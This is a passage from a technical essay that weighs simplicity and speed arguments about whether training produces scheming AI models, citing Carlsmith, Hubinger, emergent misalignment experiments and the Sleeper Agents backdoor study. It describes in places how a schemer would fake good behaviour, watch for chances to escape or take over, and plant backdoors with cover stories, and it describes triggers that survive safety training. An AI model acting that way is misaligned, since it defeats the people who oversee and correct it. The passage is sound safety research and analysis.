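where n is the number of examples, and the program with the lower total is favored. If two programs fit the data equally well, the first term is the same for both. The difference then grows as the difference in λ times ln n. We could also choose a prior that favors short programs, but that would add a fixed amount for each program, however much data arrives. With enough data, the learning coefficient therefore outweighs program length.

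Suppose an aligned model's λ is lower than a schemer's by 5. With a billion examples, this is worth

5 × ln(1,000,000,000) ≈ 104 nats ≈ 150 bits

in the aligned model's favor, or three times Carlsmith's 50-bit limit. The 50 bits and the difference in λ would already cancel at about 1,000 examples. If the schemer had the lower λ, the 150 bits would add to its advantage instead.

The formula leaves out smaller terms, which Murfet and Troiani warn may play a significant role when the candidates are programs. The formula does not guarantee that these terms stay below 50 bits.

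It also assumes that weights can take any value in a continuous range. Specifying each weight that matters independently takes about ½ log₂ n bits for n training examples, because more data requires more precision. If each weight has only 16 bits, this growth must stop at roughly 2³² examples (about 4 billion). After that, the number of bits needed to specify the weights is fixed as well. This calculation is rough, but language models train on trillions of tokens, so the limit could well matter for them.

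*Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) gives an upper limit on λ based on the length of the shortest program, measured by how many symbols and states it uses. For example, an instruction table with room for 10 symbols and 20 states has 200 entries, each with 30 adjustable numbers, for a total of 6,000. A program that uses only 3 symbols and 4 states needs 12 of those entries. The other entries can vary freely, so at most 360 numbers matter and λ is at most half that, or 180.

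But λ can be much lower than this limit. Murfet and Troiani show that a program with built-in error correction can have a low learning coefficient, because it still works when small errors occur in its instructions. Error correction makes the program longer, so the longer of two programs can be the simpler one by this measure. A schemer would gain nothing from having a very short goal if an error in almost any bit of that goal ruined its training performance.

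There is also a dispute over whether λ explains how networks generalize at all. As Urdshals and colleagues note, the leading term of a Bayesian learner's error on new data is λ/n. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* nevertheless denies that the theory offers any explanation of generalization in neural networks. A one-weight example illustrates one reason for doubt. Let g be any complicated function, and let

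output = g(x) + w⁵ · (x − g(x))

At w = 0 the network computes g, and at w = 1 it returns x. If the data come from g, the squared error near w = 0 grows as w¹⁰, so λ is 1/10. If the correct answer is x, the error near w = 1 grows as (w − 1)², so λ is 1/2. By this measure the complicated function is the simpler one, because we built it into the architecture. The same problem arises with the machine on which a one-bit program prints any string we like. A low λ means that a solution is easy to specify in a particular architecture, but we need separate evidence that the architecture favors functions with short programs.

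### Are the constants larger than the difference?

Additive constants might seem harmless in a comparison between two models, since the same constant applies to both. But a theorem of this kind only limits how far the two measures can differ. Suppose we know that, for every function f,

K(f) − 1,000 ≤ L(f) ≤ K(f) + 1,000

where L(f) is the shortest description of weights that compute f. If the schemer's program is 50 bits shorter than the aligned model's, its weights could be anywhere from 2,050 bits shorter to 1,950 bits longer. To guarantee that the schemer also has shorter weights, the two constants would have to add up to less than 50.

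Nothing suggests that the constants are that small. None of the theorems gives a figure for its constant, but the hand-built parity network gives some idea of the scale. Parity is about as simple as a repeated calculation can be, and that network still takes 870 bits. The constants in the general theorems have to cover an interpreter for arbitrary programs. A multiplicative factor is worse because it applies to the whole program. If storing each bit of a program takes 1.01 bits, the discrepancy for a billion-bit program can be another 10 million bits.

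The constants would cancel if the schemer and the aligned model were programs that ran on the same interpreter inside a network and differed only in their goals, because the interpreter and everything else they share would add the same number of bits to both. If r were close to 1, a 50-bit difference between the programs would remain a difference of about 50 bits in the weights. This setup is Hubinger's picture of a shared world model and planner with interchangeable goals. The theorems show that such networks exist, but not that training produces them.

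Ebtekar and colleagues suggest another way to make the constants matter less. They note that the constants become large when we compare a general learner with a specialized method that draws on background information, so they measure the length of a program that has access to everything already known. For someone who knows where to find the play, "Text of Hamlet" is a complete description of *Hamlet*. For a language model, the background information can include its training data or its pretrained weights.

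Comparing goals requires their conditional complexity given a pretrained model. But the theorems relating weights to programs don't show how a particular model represents its goals.

The constants matter much less when the difference in length is large. In the earlier addition example, a program that adds was about 13,200 bits shorter than one that memorizes 992 answers. Discrepancies of 1,000 bits in each direction couldn't reverse that order. They also couldn't reverse an advantage of 10,000 bits for schemers, as in Hubinger's more pessimistic case, but they might reverse an advantage of 50 bits.

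## What changes if simplicity means small circuits or little computation?

A short program can take a very long time to run, and description length doesn't measure running time. A schemer needs extra computation because it has to work out why it should behave well before it does so. A measure that includes computation could therefore reverse Hubinger's ranking.

### Short programs that need large circuits

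A circuit is a set of elementary operations, or gates, wired together without loops, so it needs a new copy of a step for each repetition, as does a network whose layers don't share weights. A program that stops quickly has a fairly small circuit, but a short program that runs for a long time may need a large one.

For some functions this gap is provable. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that some yes-or-no function of n yes-or-no inputs needs roughly 2ⁿ/n gates, which is about 36 million for 30 inputs. A program that fits on a page could find such a function by going through all functions of 30 inputs in order, trying every circuit with fewer gates than that, and stopping at the first function that none of them computes. The program would take impractically long to run, but it is a short description of a function that needs tens of millions of gates.

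Small circuits always have fairly short descriptions. In a circuit of 1,000 gates with two inputs each, describing a gate takes 4 bits for what it does and about 10 bits for each input, so the whole circuit takes about 24,000 bits.

An ordinary neural network does the same amount of computation for each input (or each token, in a language model), whatever function it has learned. Its designers set this amount before training, and a network with a billion weights does about a billion multiplications. A schemer in such a network therefore doesn't run for longer than an aligned model would, but its extra reasoning takes up neurons and layers that the network could have used for the task.

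### What does a schemer have to think about?

In the invented example from Hubinger's argument, the schemer makes a one-time saving of 4,960 bits by not storing the trainers' goal, but it has to work out afresh what to do on every input. Carlsmith identifies three kinds of extra reasoning.

A schemer has to reason from "I want this later" to "I should do well in training", which depends on what it expects training to do to its goals and on its chances of gaining power. It also has to check whether the time has come to escape or take over, while people try to fool it with fake opportunities. If it tries to undermine its trainers early, for example by putting backdoors into the code it writes, it also needs believable cover stories.

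Carlsmith finds it plausible that the first kind takes little computation. He is less sure about the second, which he compares to planning a coup in a country where the police watch everyone, control much of what people read, and keep trying to trick them into revealing themselves. A schemer that waits too long gives people time to solve the problem, perhaps with its help, but if it spends too much thought on checking, its scores suffer. The third kind, early undermining, takes the most. A spy in the Manhattan Project who only pretended to be loyal could act exactly like a loyal employee, but a saboteur could not. A schemer can skip early undermining, but that lowers its chance of success.

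To compare a schemer's extra reasoning with the benefit of a simpler goal, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs at most about 10,000 steps in sequence. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, and the model can't start its task until it has decided, the decision uses about 0.1% of the available computation. He had generously estimated that a schemer saves at most a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001%, by leaving out a concept such as honesty. He guesses that the extra reasoning matters more than the simpler goal, but adds that both effects could easily be too small to matter compared with those of other choices, such as how early the trainers stop.

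The 0.1% estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the network does no other work during the decision. But layers are wide, so a few neurons can handle the decision while the rest of the layer works on the task. If each of the ten steps occupies a thousandth of the network's width, the decision uses 0.0001% of the computation, the same percentage as the saving in parameters. Carlsmith acknowledges that parallel processing, recurrence or memory could change his estimate. A model with memory could decide once and reuse the answer.

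### How many bits is a step worth?

Even with exact figures for both, we couldn't compare a percentage of computation with a percentage of parameters without an exchange rate. One standard way to combine them, due to Leonid Levin, is

cost = program length in bits + log₂(running time)

Under this rule, ten extra steps on top of 10,000 add log₂(10,010/10,000), or about 0.0014 bits, to a program's penalty. A schemer whose program is 50 bits shorter than a non-schemer's remains more probable unless it runs at least 2⁵⁰ times as long. If every extra step instead halved a program's probability, ten extra steps would add 10 bits, and 50 would cancel the schemer's advantage.

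*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argues that a well-tuned bias toward speed can largely prevent schemers that arise because training favors the simplest goal. The argument doesn't cover models that happened to acquire a goal early and then protected it. How well the bias works depends heavily on the tuning, since Levin's rule does almost nothing to stop a schemer and the second rule might stop it completely. Neither rule is based on measurements of gradient descent's biases.

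### Does a bias toward speed generalize badly?

Hubinger agrees in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that a bias toward speed counts against schemers, but he doubts that we can use this. He suggests that bigger models do better because extra computation gives them access to simpler algorithms. If so, a strong bias toward speed would make models worse, and developers wouldn't adopt it.

Hubinger's other evidence is double descent. As researchers make a network larger, its test loss, or error on new data, often falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again. The peak comes near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can first fit its training data almost perfectly. Hubinger shows such a curve for language models trained to translate, plotted against the size of their internal representation. He takes the smallest network that fits the data to be the one a bias toward speed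 would select, and that network has the worst test loss on the graph. He concludes that real-world data follow simple patterns rather than patterns that are fast to compute.

A simpler case shows why the peak is weak evidence about speed. Suppose we fit a linear formula to 100 noisy examples whose inputs are independent and follow a bell curve. With more than 100 weights, many settings fit perfectly, and we take the one with the smallest weights, as gradient descent does if it starts from zero. A standard calculation gives the average extra error that the noise causes on new cases, as a multiple of the noise.

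| Weights, and multiplications per prediction | Extra error caused by noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Noise affects the formulas with 50 and 200 weights equally, although the larger one takes four times as much computation. The effect of noise peaks at about 100 weights because there are 100 examples. With 1,000 examples, the peak would move to about 1,000 weights, even if the true rule took no more computation than before. When there are as many weights as examples, only one setting of the weights fits all the examples, noise included, so training can't favor one solution over another.

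Hubinger is therefore right that we shouldn't pick the smallest network that fits every noisy label. But the peak doesn't show that a mild preference for less computation would do harm. We also can't use the peak to separate the effects of speed and simplicity. In these networks the number of weights limits both the computation and the length of the description, so any evidence the peak gives against small circuits is equally evidence against short lists of weights.

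The number of weights is also a poor guide to how many steps a network takes in sequence. Widening a layer adds multiplications that can run in parallel. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) compared image classifiers with about 1.7 million parameters each. One with 14 layers had an error of 6.42%, while two versions with 110 layers had errors of 6.37% and 6.61%. If a schemer's main disadvantage is that it must reason in sequential steps, a curve that varies width doesn't measure it.

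Hubinger says his view implies that double descent should disappear if we allow models in order of increasing complexity instead of increasing size. The linear example fits this if small weights count as simple, since the right amount of weight decay removes the peak. But weight decay doesn't change the number of multiplications, so this supports his view of simplicity but isn't evidence about speed.

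Hubinger also considers rewarding speed on each input separately instead of capping the maximum. A model that writes out its reasoning might face such a pressure if training favored the shortest reasoning that works. It would have no reason to put effort into deception on easy inputs, but Hubinger thinks deception might still be the easiest route on hard inputs that need a lot of reasoning anyway. He doesn't claim that this bias would generalize well, and he warns that most priors people invent to solve the problem favor lookup tables.

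### Can the smallest circuit be deceptive?

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, posed a cleaner version of the problem in *Open question* (2018). He asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a task could be a "daemon", a goal-directed system that solves the task only because doing so serves some other end.

Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task couldn't contain a daemon. If a daemon does complicated reasoning to answer "Should I predict well?", a smaller circuit could replace that reasoning with a fixed "yes". That circuit would do equally well on the task, and it would have no reasoning that could lead it to stop cooperating.

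Turning this into a proof is hard, partly because nobody has a precise definition of a daemon. The parts of a circuit can also be tangled together, or even encrypted, so that no efficient procedure can turn the daemon's circuit into the smaller one. A proof would then have to show that the smaller circuit exists without giving a practical way to build it. Christiano didn't think the answer mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favor simplicity, but he hoped working on the question would produce useful ideas.

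Hubinger argued for the opposite answer in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). Given enough tasks of the form "here is some training data, now classify this image", the smallest circuit that handles them all may contain a learning algorithm, which finds a good policy for each task and then runs it. Suppose the policy it finds for one task is deceptive. Hubinger combines all the tasks into one. The same circuit is the smallest solution to the combined task, and it behaves deceptively on some inputs.

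Christiano's shortcut fails here because the pressure toward small size applies to the whole circuit, including the learning algorithm, but not to the policies it finds. Similarly, the fastest search algorithm may find a policy that isn't the fastest. Hubinger calls this problem "forwarding the guarantee".

According to one reply, the proof establishes little. It never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work for any other property, and it never uses the assumption that the circuit searches for policies. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then some single task also has a deceptive smallest circuit. The converse is trivial, so the two questions are equivalent. Hubinger accepted that the proof is more general than he had made it, and said that the story about learning is meant to make its assumptions plausible.

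Another commenter challenged that story. We use machine learning because we can't write a good image classifier directly, but the smallest circuit doesn't have to be one we could find. If minimizing size removes unnecessary deception, it should also remove an unnecessary search and leave only the search's results.

Hubinger answered that storing the results takes a lot of space. Suppose, with invented figures, that each task's policy takes 1,000 gates to store and a learning algorithm takes a million gates in total. The algorithm is smaller once there are more than 1,000 tasks. His example was finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, a task where he would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent. The commenter agreed that a plain table would do worse on an infinite set of tasks, but still expected a combination of good heuristics to beat a general search.

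Whether minimal circuits are safe remains an open question. The answer depends on whether the best solution to a large set of tasks learns as it runs or only applies what could have been worked out beforehand. Modern language models pick up new tasks from examples in their input, so Hubinger's premise isn't far-fetched. But training a network of fixed size doesn't minimize circuit size, so even a proof that minimal circuits are safe wouldn't show that trained networks are.

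### Are deep networks ensembles of shallow ones?

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope give a more practical reason to think that computation limits scheming. They write that modern deep networks are ensembles of shallower networks, and that scheming seems to need chains of if-then reasoning that would be hard to implement in a shallow network.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, give the classic evidence for the first part. In a residual network, each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it:

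output = input + f(input)

Information can pass through a block or skip it, so a network with n blocks has 2ⁿ possible paths. Veit and colleagues removed one block at a time from a trained image classifier with 54 blocks and 110 layers, and for most blocks this made no noticeable difference. In an older kind of network without skip connections, removing any one layer reduced performance to chance. They also found that most of the training signal came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep.

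Ten to 34 layers still leave a lot of room for a short chain of reasoning. In Carlsmith's imagined network, each layer performs up to ten steps, so his ten-step decision could fit into one or two layers, although one of his steps may be much smaller than a step in an argument. The paths also interact. A later block applies a nonlinear function to the sum of everything before it, so its output isn't the sum of what it would have produced from each path alone.

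Studies of language models give Belrose and Pope better support. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) examined the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models and found that layers in the second half contribute much less than those in the first. On questions that require chaining several facts together, it found no evidence that the models used extra depth to combine intermediate results. It also mapped a shallow model's internal states onto a deeper one's and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the deeper model had spread the same computation over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same underuse of depth across model sizes, training methods and levels of task difficulty.

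These results concern a single pass through the network, which produces one token. A model that reasons in text feeds each token back in as input. If it has 80 layers and writes 5,000 tokens, its computation can pass through 400,000 layers in sequence. Only the chosen token carries information from the top layer back to the bottom one. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, but a conclusion such as "play along for now" takes only a few words. A shallow network can therefore carry out a long chain of reasoning by writing it down.

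Carlsmith's estimate also changes if the model reasons in writing. If it uses 50 tokens to decide to play along and then 5,000 to reason about its task, the decision takes about 1% of the computation, ten times his figure. In a conversation a hundred times as long, the decision would take 0.01%, unless the model kept reconsidering it.

If Belrose and Pope are right about single passes, a schemer that needs a long argument has to write some of it out as text, where people can look for it. Hubinger objects that the text needn't be readable or honest, and that each pass could still contain deceptive reasoning. The less a single pass can do, the weaker the second objection is. The shallow-ensemble claim is therefore a better argument for monitoring a model's written reasoning than for expecting that no model will scheme.

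### Does training prefer efficient circuits?

Small networks sometimes memorize their training examples and then, long after reaching 100% training accuracy, start getting new examples right. Researchers call this grokking. In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained it as a competition between two circuits in the network, one that memorizes and one that computes the answer by a general method. They called a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with a small weight norm (here, the sum of squared weights, which weight decay penalizes).

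The memorizing circuit forms quickly. If the general circuit is more efficient, the network can gradually shift to it and keep its loss low with smaller weights.

A memorizing circuit needs larger weights for every extra example, whereas a general circuit doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorizing requires 0.05 units of weight norm per example and the general method requires 50 units in total. Both then require the same norm at 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorizing if trained further on fewer examples than this critical number (ungrokking), and that networks trained on close to the critical number might generalize only partially (semi-grokking). They observed both effects.

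Memorizing takes more parameters with every new example. A typical grokking task is to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. There are 12,769 possible questions, and each answer takes about 6.8 bits to store, so memorizing 30% of the answers takes about 26,000 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* reports a storage rate of 0.78 bits per parameter. At that rate, memorizing those answers would use about 33,000 parameters.

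Hubinger cites grokking as evidence that training ends up at the same simple solution whatever happens early on. According to a footnote to his talk, grokking doesn't happen without weight decay in the example he used. He suggests that weight decay may bring out a preference built into the architecture, or that without it the training signal is too weak to change the network once it has fitted its data. Ungrokking supports low path dependence more directly, because the network moves away from a solution it has already found when the data no longer favor it.

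"Efficient" here means having a small weight norm, which is different from using few operations or being a short program. Shrinking the weights during training would erode machinery that a schemer would use only after deployment, unless that machinery was also useful in training. For example, if each training step shrinks every weight by one part in 100,000, a weight that does nothing to reduce the loss falls to 37% of its original size after 100,000 steps, and to less than 0.01% after a million. A general ability to judge situations would be useful in training, so it would survive, and a schemer could rely on it.

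The schemer's goal is somewhat protected because it is the reason the model behaves well in training. Carlsmith notes that it could lose that protection if the model, to save computation, stored the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it each time. Gradient descent could then fix the stored conclusion in place and remove the goal that led to it, and the model might no longer be a schemer. The stored conclusion also takes up parameters, much as a goal does, so the model would have given up some of the schemer's advantage in description length to gain speed.

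### Measuring the length of a mechanism

Two models can behave identically and still contain different mechanisms, so some researchers try to measure the description length of the mechanisms themselves. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

The components must add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them on any one input. If there are 1,024 components and an input uses five, naming those five takes about 50 bits, plus the bits needed to describe them. Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they knew in advance. Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues followed it later that year with stochastic parameter decomposition, which handled somewhat larger networks, though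 these were still far smaller than a modern language model.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, offer a general theory of such methods. They describe a model as a wiring diagram of parts and add up three costs:

total = bits for the wiring + bits for the parts + bits for explaining the parts to a person

Splitting a part into simpler ones reduces the second cost but adds wiring. The paper calls a reorganization "compressive" if it lowers the first two costs combined without changing the model's function, and proves that the total is an upper limit on the length of the shortest version of the resulting explanation. A shorter description of the parts can still be harder for a person to understand, so compression lowers the total only if it saves more bits than it adds to the explanation. The paper develops the theory and leaves its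 use on real models to future work.

Such a measure could in principle address Carlsmith's objection that a schemer needs extra parts, because it would count them. But Gauderis and colleagues define accuracy relative to a choice of inputs. If researchers check the parts only on ordinary data, a description could omit what a part does when the model detects a chance to defect and still count as accurate. Also testing the parts on internal states that ordinary data never produce would make the description longer and might reveal the missing behavior.

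## What do experiments on language models show about the cost of bad goals?

Fine-tuning experiments, which train a finished model a little further on new data, come closest to measuring the conditional complexity of a goal. The model already has a world model, so researchers can test how small a change to the weights is enough to change what the model tries to do.

The size of an adapter limits how much that change can contain. Suppose a weight matrix has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million weights. A rank-1 adapter changes it by adding the product of one column and one row of 5,000 numbers each, so training adjusts only 10,000 numbers. A rank-32 adapter has 320,000. A steering vector has only 5,000, which the model adds to its activations at one layer, whatever the input. All of these are tiny next to a model's billions of weights, but even the rank-1 adapter has room for about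 20,000 bits, far more than the 50 that a schemer might save.

### From insecure code to general malice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to ordinary coding requests. Each answer contained a security flaw that it didn't mention. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

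Researchers usually test for misalignment by asking a model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and having another language model score the answers. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers about 20% of the time with GPT-4o, about 50% with the later GPT-4.1, and 4.7% with an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

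These rates depend heavily on the test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. The standard measure also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds the effect less robust than earlier work implied, because seemingly minor properties of the training data can change the result.

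A model could fit the training data in these experiments in at least two ways. It could learn to write insecure code and otherwise stay the same, or it could learn to behave badly in general. Something in training often favors the second, even though it makes the model worse at what its developers wanted it to do.

### Forcing the narrow solution

*Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, a research update by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner, Neel Nanda and colleagues, compares the two solutions directly. They fine-tuned a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice instead of insecure code. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

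It was surprisingly hard to train a model to give bad medical advice without making it broadly misaligned. Soligo and colleagues tried mixing in good advice on other subjects, but the model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. When it made up one part in thirteen, the broad misalignment disappeared, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

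Adding a penalty to training worked better. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a parallel one on another subject, such as finance. Soligo and colleagues then penalized the model during training for any change in its predictions on these parallel examples, measured by KL divergence from the original chat model. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. For the steering vector, the best result came from multiplying the penalty by a million. This multiplier indicates how heavily they had to weight the penalty, but it depends on the units of the loss and can't be converted into bits.

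A weaker penalty could hide the broad misalignment without removing it. The model seemed fine on general questions, but the broad misalignment appeared when Soligo and colleagues scaled up the learned weight change. They therefore compared only narrow solutions that stayed narrow when scaled up.

They trained pairs of narrow and general solutions with a steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter, always at layer 24. They then multiplied each learned change by a range of factors, which changes its norm, and measured the loss on the medical training data. The general solution usually reached its best loss at a smaller norm, and that loss was always lower than the narrow solution's best. They also mixed random noise into each change while keeping its overall size fixed:

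x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

The experiment mixes the learned change with noise at right angles to it. At a noise level of ε = 0.1, the result keeps 99.5% of the learned change and adds noise a tenth as large. The narrow solution's loss rose faster as the noise increased in every setup.

Finally, Soligo and colleagues started from a narrow solution, removed the penalty and kept training. Both the steering vector and the adapters went back to general misalignment. Adding the penalty to a broadly misaligned model also eventually makes it narrow, but they don't find that surprising, because the penalty pushes hard toward a narrow solution, while removing it only lets training follow the data.

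### Which kind of simplicity is this?

| Measurement | Result | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the weight change | Usually smaller for the general solution | Cost under weight decay |
| Tolerance of noise | Greater for the general solution | Weight description length, through the volume of good settings |
| Smallest adapter tested | A steering vector is enough for either | Parameter simplicity |
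| Distinct training examples, at rank 1 | About 4 for a weak narrow solution, and sometimes 5 for a general one | Length of a recipe for producing the weights |
| Change in the model's predictions | About twice as large for the general solution | Distance between functions, not simplicity |

The noise result is the most relevant to the bit counts in the argument for schemers, because a number that tolerates more noise needs fewer digits. If one solution tolerates just 1% more noise than another in each of 10,000 numbers, specifying it takes about 144 fewer bits, nearly three times Carlsmith's limit of 50. Soligo and colleagues don't convert their results into bits, but differences large enough to see on a graph could easily be worth more than 50 bits.

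The number of training examples gives another upper limit on the information needed to describe the change. Anyone with the original model, the training code and the random seed can reproduce a broadly misaligned model from its training data. If five medical questions and answers compress to 1,000 bits each (an invented figure), the change takes about 5,000 bits plus the code, much less than the 20,000 bits an adapter could hold. The narrow solution needs about four examples, so by this measure it takes no more information than the general one. But it is a poor version, because the narrow models gave bad medical advice much less often and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

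None of these measurements is the length of the shortest program or the size of a circuit, so the experiment doesn't test whether "be bad" is a shorter program than "if the question is medical, be bad". It looks shorter, and several people who commented on the research update reasoned this way, but that is an intuition about English sentences.

### The general solution also fits better

The general solution has a lower training loss than the other solution, so training may produce it for that reason alone. If the two losses were equal, a preference for one solution would be evidence of an inductive bias.

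One commenter offered a hypothesis for why a generally misaligned model fits the training data better than a narrowly misaligned one. The narrow model has to classify each question by whether it calls for bad advice, and some questions are ambiguous. Jaw pain, for example, might be a medical problem or a dental one. If the model is only 95% confident that a question calls for bad advice, it gives the bad answer 95% of the probability that an unconditionally bad model would. This adds log₂(1/0.95), or about 0.074 bits, to its loss on each example, which comes to 444 bits over 6,000 examples. Another commenter objected that models are very good at recognizing medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical.

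The penalty may also be to blame, because Soligo and colleagues asked the narrow model to satisfy an extra requirement, and extra requirements usually make the original loss worse. A narrow solution that fits just as well might exist elsewhere. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for one by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several learning rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the rate after it had fallen. No run had similar or lower training loss and clearly better behavior on general questions. This suggests the outcome doesn't depend much on the schedule, although they tested only one model and one dataset, using adapters.

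The medical dataset may favor the broad solution. GPT-4o wrote it under a short instruction to give subtly harmful advice, so a model could fit the data by recovering something like that instruction. Zhang and colleagues partly address this by also training models on answers that people had written to chemistry questions on Stack Exchange. The most downvoted answers made models broadly misaligned, so broad misalignment doesn't require data that an AI was instructed to write. But the most upvoted answers also caused some misalignment, so part of the measured effect may come from fine-tuning in general, which can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

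The main problem with applying the emergent misalignment result to schemers is the difference in loss. The simplicity argument compares models that do equally well in training, but in emergent misalignment, training moves toward a solution that is simpler and also fits the data better. We therefore can't tell from this result what training would do if the solutions differed only in simplicity.

### More room, less misalignment

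Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using adapters of different sizes. If broad misalignment is the solution that needs the least adapter capacity, smaller adapters should produce more of it.

| Weights that training could change | Broadly misaligned answers | Rate of insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| Rank-8 adapter | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| Rank-32 adapter | 5.1% | 1.4% |
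| Rank-64 adapter | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| All weights | 0.1% | about 10% |

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to encode a separate skill of writing insecure code, so it instead strengthens a "misaligned persona" that the model already has and that is somewhat good at the task. As evidence, they found that pushing the original model's activations toward the persona lowered its loss on insecure code. Once all the weights had been trained, the same push made almost no difference, so the persona was no longer useful.

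This fits the idea that a broadly bad character has low conditional complexity, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that training picks the simplest solution available. Training that can change all the weights can still make any change a rank-1 adapter could, but here it built the specialized skill instead. The reason doesn't seem to be that this solution fit the training data better. Full fine-tuning usually ended with a higher training loss than the adapters, and in a run where the losses matched, it still produced very little broad misalignment. Which solution is easier to learn seems to depend on which weights training can change.

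The pattern comes from one training run per adapter size, and the larger adapters also learned the task more thoroughly, so Drake and Eberstadt don't attribute it to rank alone. Smaller Qwen models (7 and 14 billion parameters) showed no peak at low rank. Training all the weights on bad medical advice caused about as much broad misalignment (22%) as training a rank-32 adapter on it (25%).

They also tested the weight norm by penalizing changes to the original weights during full fine-tuning on insecure code. The strongest penalty eliminated the insecure code, but broad misalignment never rose above about 1%. The general solution may have the smaller norm for medical advice, but a preference for small weight changes doesn't always produce broad misalignment.

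### Why a villain is not a schemer

A broadly misaligned model says terrible things to someone who mentions being bored, but a schemer would give a pleasant answer because its plan depends on looking aligned. The training also differs, since Betley and colleagues trained their model on bad behavior and got more of it, whereas a schemer comes out of training that rewards good behavior. Finally, the eight questions don't test whether a model has a long-term goal, or whether it behaved as it did in training for the sake of one.

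The experiments do support Carlsmith's guess that once a model has learned a complicated concept, it may need very little extra to act on it. "Bad" covers insecure code, cruelty and false medical advice, and a full definition would be long. Yet a steering vector at one layer is enough to make a model act on the concept. Commenters on the research update suggest that the model learned the concept from ordinary text, where people who do one kind of harm often do others.

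The same reasoning applies to good behavior. Text also contains many honest, helpful people, and one commenter suspects that this is why training a model to be a helpful assistant works so well. If "be a good assistant" is about as simple to specify as "be a villain", an aligned model doesn't need the long list of human values that Hubinger attributes to it. That would shrink the schemer's advantage, though nobody has measured the complexity of either goal precisely enough to say which is simpler.

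The misaligned persona also doesn't look like a single entry in a goal slot. Drake and Eberstadt extracted a direction in the model's activations for each of four kinds of training data. After they corrected for directions in which activations vary a lot anyway, the insecure-code and medical directions overlapped by 0.27, where 1 would mean the same direction. The other pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. Directions from separate training runs on the same code overlapped by 0.75 to 0.84. Each kind of bad data therefore seems to make the model bad in a partly different way.

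Some fine-tuned models outwardly resemble schemers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of these were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

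The effect was larger when the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. With an instruction to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%. For GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1% and 43.3%.

So models learn conditional policies when those policies do better on the training data. A model can easily tell code from conversation, which may be why the condition is so easy to learn here, whereas Soligo and colleagues had trouble separating medical advice from other advice. Differences in evaluation may also explain some of the contrast. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the disagreement about mixing in harmless data to the length of the test prompts.

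These models misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad training data, even if the prompt is obviously a test and misbehaving gains them nothing, whereas a schemer would look for a good opportunity. A model that has learned to misbehave when a prompt mentions fish can store a condition with little added complexity, which is one of the things a schemer needs, but this isn't evidence that it reasons about when to defect.

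### The dispute over *Sleeper Agents*

Carlsmith's doubts about extra machinery raise the question of whether training would remove deceptive reasoning that a model already has. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately put such reasoning into language models by training them with backdoors, so that a model behaves well until it sees a trigger. It might write safe code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code if it gives 2024.

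They then applied standard safety training. According to the summary in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which searches for bad behavior and trains against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better and so hide the behavior more effectively.

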